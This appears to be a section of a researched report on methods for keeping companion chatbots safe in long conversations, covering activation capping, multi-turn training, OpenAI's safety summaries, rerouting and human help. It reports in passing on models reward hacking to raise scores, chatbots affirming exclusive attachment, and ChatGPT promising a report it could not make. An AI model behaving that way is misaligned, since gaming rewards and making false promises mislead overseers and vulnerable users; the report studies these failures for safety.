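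The limit also depends on language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B and compared each direction with the English one. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, Spanish scored 0.91 and Swahili 0.38. The model's ordinary state needed no correction under the English limit when it used English, but fell below that limit in all 30 other languages. The English limit would therefore constantly correct a Swahili speaker's chatbot, even when it hadn't drifted. The researchers didn't test how this would affect its replies, but they recommend considering a separate limit for each language.

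An app that rents a model through an ordinary text interface can't use capping, because the interface gives it no access to the model's internal numbers. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) tested a narrower version of capping in one conversation, applying it to Qwen only while the model wrote its replies. This kept Qwen near the assistant end during those replies, but the experiment measured only its internal position, not whether the replies were safer.

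### Training on whole conversations

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring system rewards some of them, and training makes similar replies more likely. Training on whole conversations in this way can give a model practice that it doesn't get from short exchanges, provided the reward covers the right behaviour.

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to play three kinds of simulated user consistently: a patient, a student and a casual conversation partner. After each message, a model judge checked whether it fitted the written persona, and the result was used as the reward. Compared with the untrained model, consistency rose by 58.5% for the conversation partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. It remained high in longer conversations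 of up to 60 turns.

The patient role is the most revealing one for companion chatbots. Before this training, models playing someone with depression tended to become cheerful after a few turns, and the training rewarded them for continuing to act depressed. The same method would make a companion more reliably possessive if its written persona were possessive. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that consistency is not a proxy for ethical or beneficial behaviour. They add that their reward may penalise justified changes of view, and they leave consistency across several sessions to later work.

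One difficulty with rewarding safe behaviour is that when a conversation goes wrong at turn 30, the mistake that led there may have come at turn 12. *MICA* (2026) addresses this by giving each reply credit for how much it improved the simulated user's state, immediately and later. It produced better emotional support than two standard training methods, but its results don't cover safety. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) puts more weight on turns where some of the model's attempts are safe and others are not, because its behaviour on those turns is unsettled.

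Models can also learn to score higher without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that training over many turns did not prevent this by itself. Models learned habits that happened to raise their scores, such as asking several questions at once. A companion chatbot could similarly learn to mention friends in every reply, even when the user has none.

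Another risk is that high comfort scores may compensate for an unsafe answer. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trains models to act as caregivers and rewards them for reducing a patient's distress and resistance. It treats safety as a separate veto, so a soothing reply can't earn enough points to make up for being unsafe.

### OpenAI's October 2025 changes

The largest reported use of training to address these problems is in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 made with the help of more than 170 clinicians, whose work included writing ideal answers and rating replies. The company trained the model to recognise distress, avoid affirming delusions and encourage relationships with other people. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common.

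| Subject of difficult test conversations | Met OpenAI's standards, previous GPT-5 | Met OpenAI's standards, updated GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The first two columns of results come from automated tests that apply OpenAI's definitions of a good reply. The clinicians' lower figures compare the new model with GPT-4o, so they don't contradict the automated scores. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that the automated scores depend heavily on which definition of a good reply the tests use.

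OpenAI also reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. That is welcome, since the company admitted in August that safeguards can weaken, but it implies that up to one in twenty of these tests still failed. In one of the long tests, users asked for instructions for self-harm, which are fairly easy to recognise as dangerous. GPT-5.5, a later model, did very badly in Peart and colleagues' test when subtler warning signs appeared among everyday requests. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a model that handles explicit requests well can still miss scattered warning signs.

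Emotional reliance is the most relevant category for companions. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and it added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing before new releases. In its example of a good reply, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, and the model warmly answers that it wants to add to what people give the user, not replace those people. Dana's chatbot said something close to this on evening 4. The published results don't show whether the model would still say it after six weeks of affectionate evening conversations.

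### Carrying warnings from one session to the next

A model can't respond to a warning sign that is no longer in its prompt, however well it is trained. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries to keep such signs available. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about earlier signs of danger. The software keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious concern.

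Suppose a user describes a plan to hurt himself in one session and asks about medicines in the next. The question may appear harmless unless the model has the note, which lets it withhold details and respond to the danger. The note may also partly counter the effect Guo and colleagues found, in which harmless memories made a dangerous request look acceptable.

OpenAI reported these increases in safe replies on its internal tests:

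| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gave no starting rates for these tests. If 39% is a relative gain, the rate could have risen from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%, but it can't have started above 72%, because the new rate would then exceed 100%. If 39% is a gain in percentage points, the starting rate was at most 61%. Either way, the earlier version fell short in more than a quarter of these difficult cases. The gains reflect new training and policies as well as the summaries, so they don't show how much the summaries contributed.

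OpenAI also checked the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that two-thirds of the summaries had a small flaw or, on a scale from 1 to 5, that about one in six got the lowest score and the rest were perfect. The difference matters because a false summary about self-harm could affect later replies, just as a false family fact does.

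False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 in a million. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a million users, it would correctly flag 1,425 and wrongly flag 9,985, about seven false alarms for every correct one. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations.

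A false alarm can affect later replies if the software stores it. If Dana asks about overdoses for a crime story, the chatbot might answer her next question about headache tablets with a hotline number. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries in everyday chats, but an average could hide bad experiences among the few people wrongly flagged.

The notes also contain some of the most private facts a service can hold. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't say how long the limited time is or whether users can read, correct or delete a note. If users can't see the notes, they can't correct a false one, and on a shared account one partner's crisis could change the replies the other receives. But if users can delete notes, someone in danger could remove the warning. A reasonable compromise would be to let users see and dispute notes, but keep accurate ones until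 they expire.

Even an accurate safety summary might not help Dana. OpenAI limited its work on the summaries to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so her bad reaction to stopping antidepressants might not qualify for one. If it did, the summary might expire before evening 42. The summaries also don't cover growing dependence, so they wouldn't preserve the chatbot's refusal to be her only support.

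### Rerouting, breaks and fresh starts

An operator can also change the product around the model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Its published results don't separate the effects of these measures from those of the new training.

Rerouting is useful when a companion runs on a model chosen for its charm and another model handles danger better. The safer model still needs the earlier conversation to understand a message such as "I've decided". But if that conversation is full of promises of exclusive companionship, the safer model may begin to imitate them. GPT-5.4 did this to some extent when Moore and colleagues gave it transcripts written mostly by an older model.

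Break reminders, like the notices that some laws require every three hours, depend only on how long someone chats in one sitting, so they suit someone like Allan Brooks better than Dana. A reminder triggered by behaviour, such as cancelling plans to keep chatting, would reach her sooner, but the software would have to monitor her social life.

Starting a new session breaks an unhealthy pattern only if neither the software nor the user restores it. Some users in Moore and colleagues' logs did so by pasting in text. A useful restart would keep facts about the user and the chatbot's boundaries, but leave out the chatbot's earlier declarations of exclusive attachment. Timing also matters, because closing the conversation just after someone has mentioned suicide could leave them alone when they most need help.

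A change of subject may achieve part of the same effect. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations without capping, the model playing a corrupt broker gradually moved back towards its default character as the user asked for practical explanations. It had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but when the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. Talking about recipes or a job application for an evening might therefore weaken an unhealthy pattern without an abrupt break, but a refusal rate of one half is far too low to rely on.

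When a user may be in immediate danger, the operator needs a way to involve other people. A hotline number is easy to provide, but the user still has to call it. Trained staff could do more, such as talk with the user live or help them reach a relative. The service would also need clear rules about when staff may read a private chat. With seven false alarms for every correct one, most of the chats they read would be from users who weren't in danger. The chatbot should offer this help only if it exists, unlike the report that ChatGPT promised Brooks.

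### What each method costs

| Method | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main costs and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the persona or boundaries | Instructions lose influence as the conversation grows | Slowed drift in simulated conversations but did not stop it | Extra text in the prompt. A careless rewrite can weaken the boundary |
| Activation capping | The model moves away from its default character | Cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% in two open models. A few replayed companion-like chats | Requires access to the model's internals and separate settings for each language. May flatten the persona |
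| Training for consistency | The model contradicts its written persona | Large gains for simulated users in single conversations, with one small model | Expensive. Preserves harmful traits as well as good ones |
| Training for sensitive conversations | Poor replies to distress, delusion or dependence | OpenAI's own tests and clinicians' ratings | Expensive. The companion may seem different after an update |
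| Safety summaries | The model lacks warning signs from earlier sessions | OpenAI's internal tests, without starting rates | False alarms and storage of very private facts |
| Rerouting | The current model handles danger badly | No separate results from OpenAI | A sudden change of voice when the user is vulnerable |
| Breaks and restarts | Long sittings, or a history full of unhealthy replies | Indirect, mainly from experiments on conversation history | Loss of continuity. Memory can restore the old pattern |
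| Human help | Danger that needs action outside the chat | Not tested in the studies above | Trained staff, response time and privacy |

Several of these methods can make a companion seem like a different person, as some Replika and ChatGPT users complained after updates in 2023 and 2025. Those updates changed the product for everyone, but rerouting can change a single conversation just after the user has confided something painful. A user who has told no one else may take the new voice as a rejection and stop talking.

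An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the companion's name, humour and knowledge of the user when switching to a safer model. It should also tell the user plainly that something has changed, since pretending otherwise would mean telling them another falsehood. Before a planned update, it could give users notice and let them try the new version while the old one is still available, unless the old one is too dangerous to keep running.

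Small, early corrections are less likely to cause distress. If Dana's chatbot asks about her friends every few evenings from the first week, the question becomes part of the character she knows. If it first asks about them on evening 41, after telling her the night before that she needed nobody else, even a good reply may feel like abandonment.
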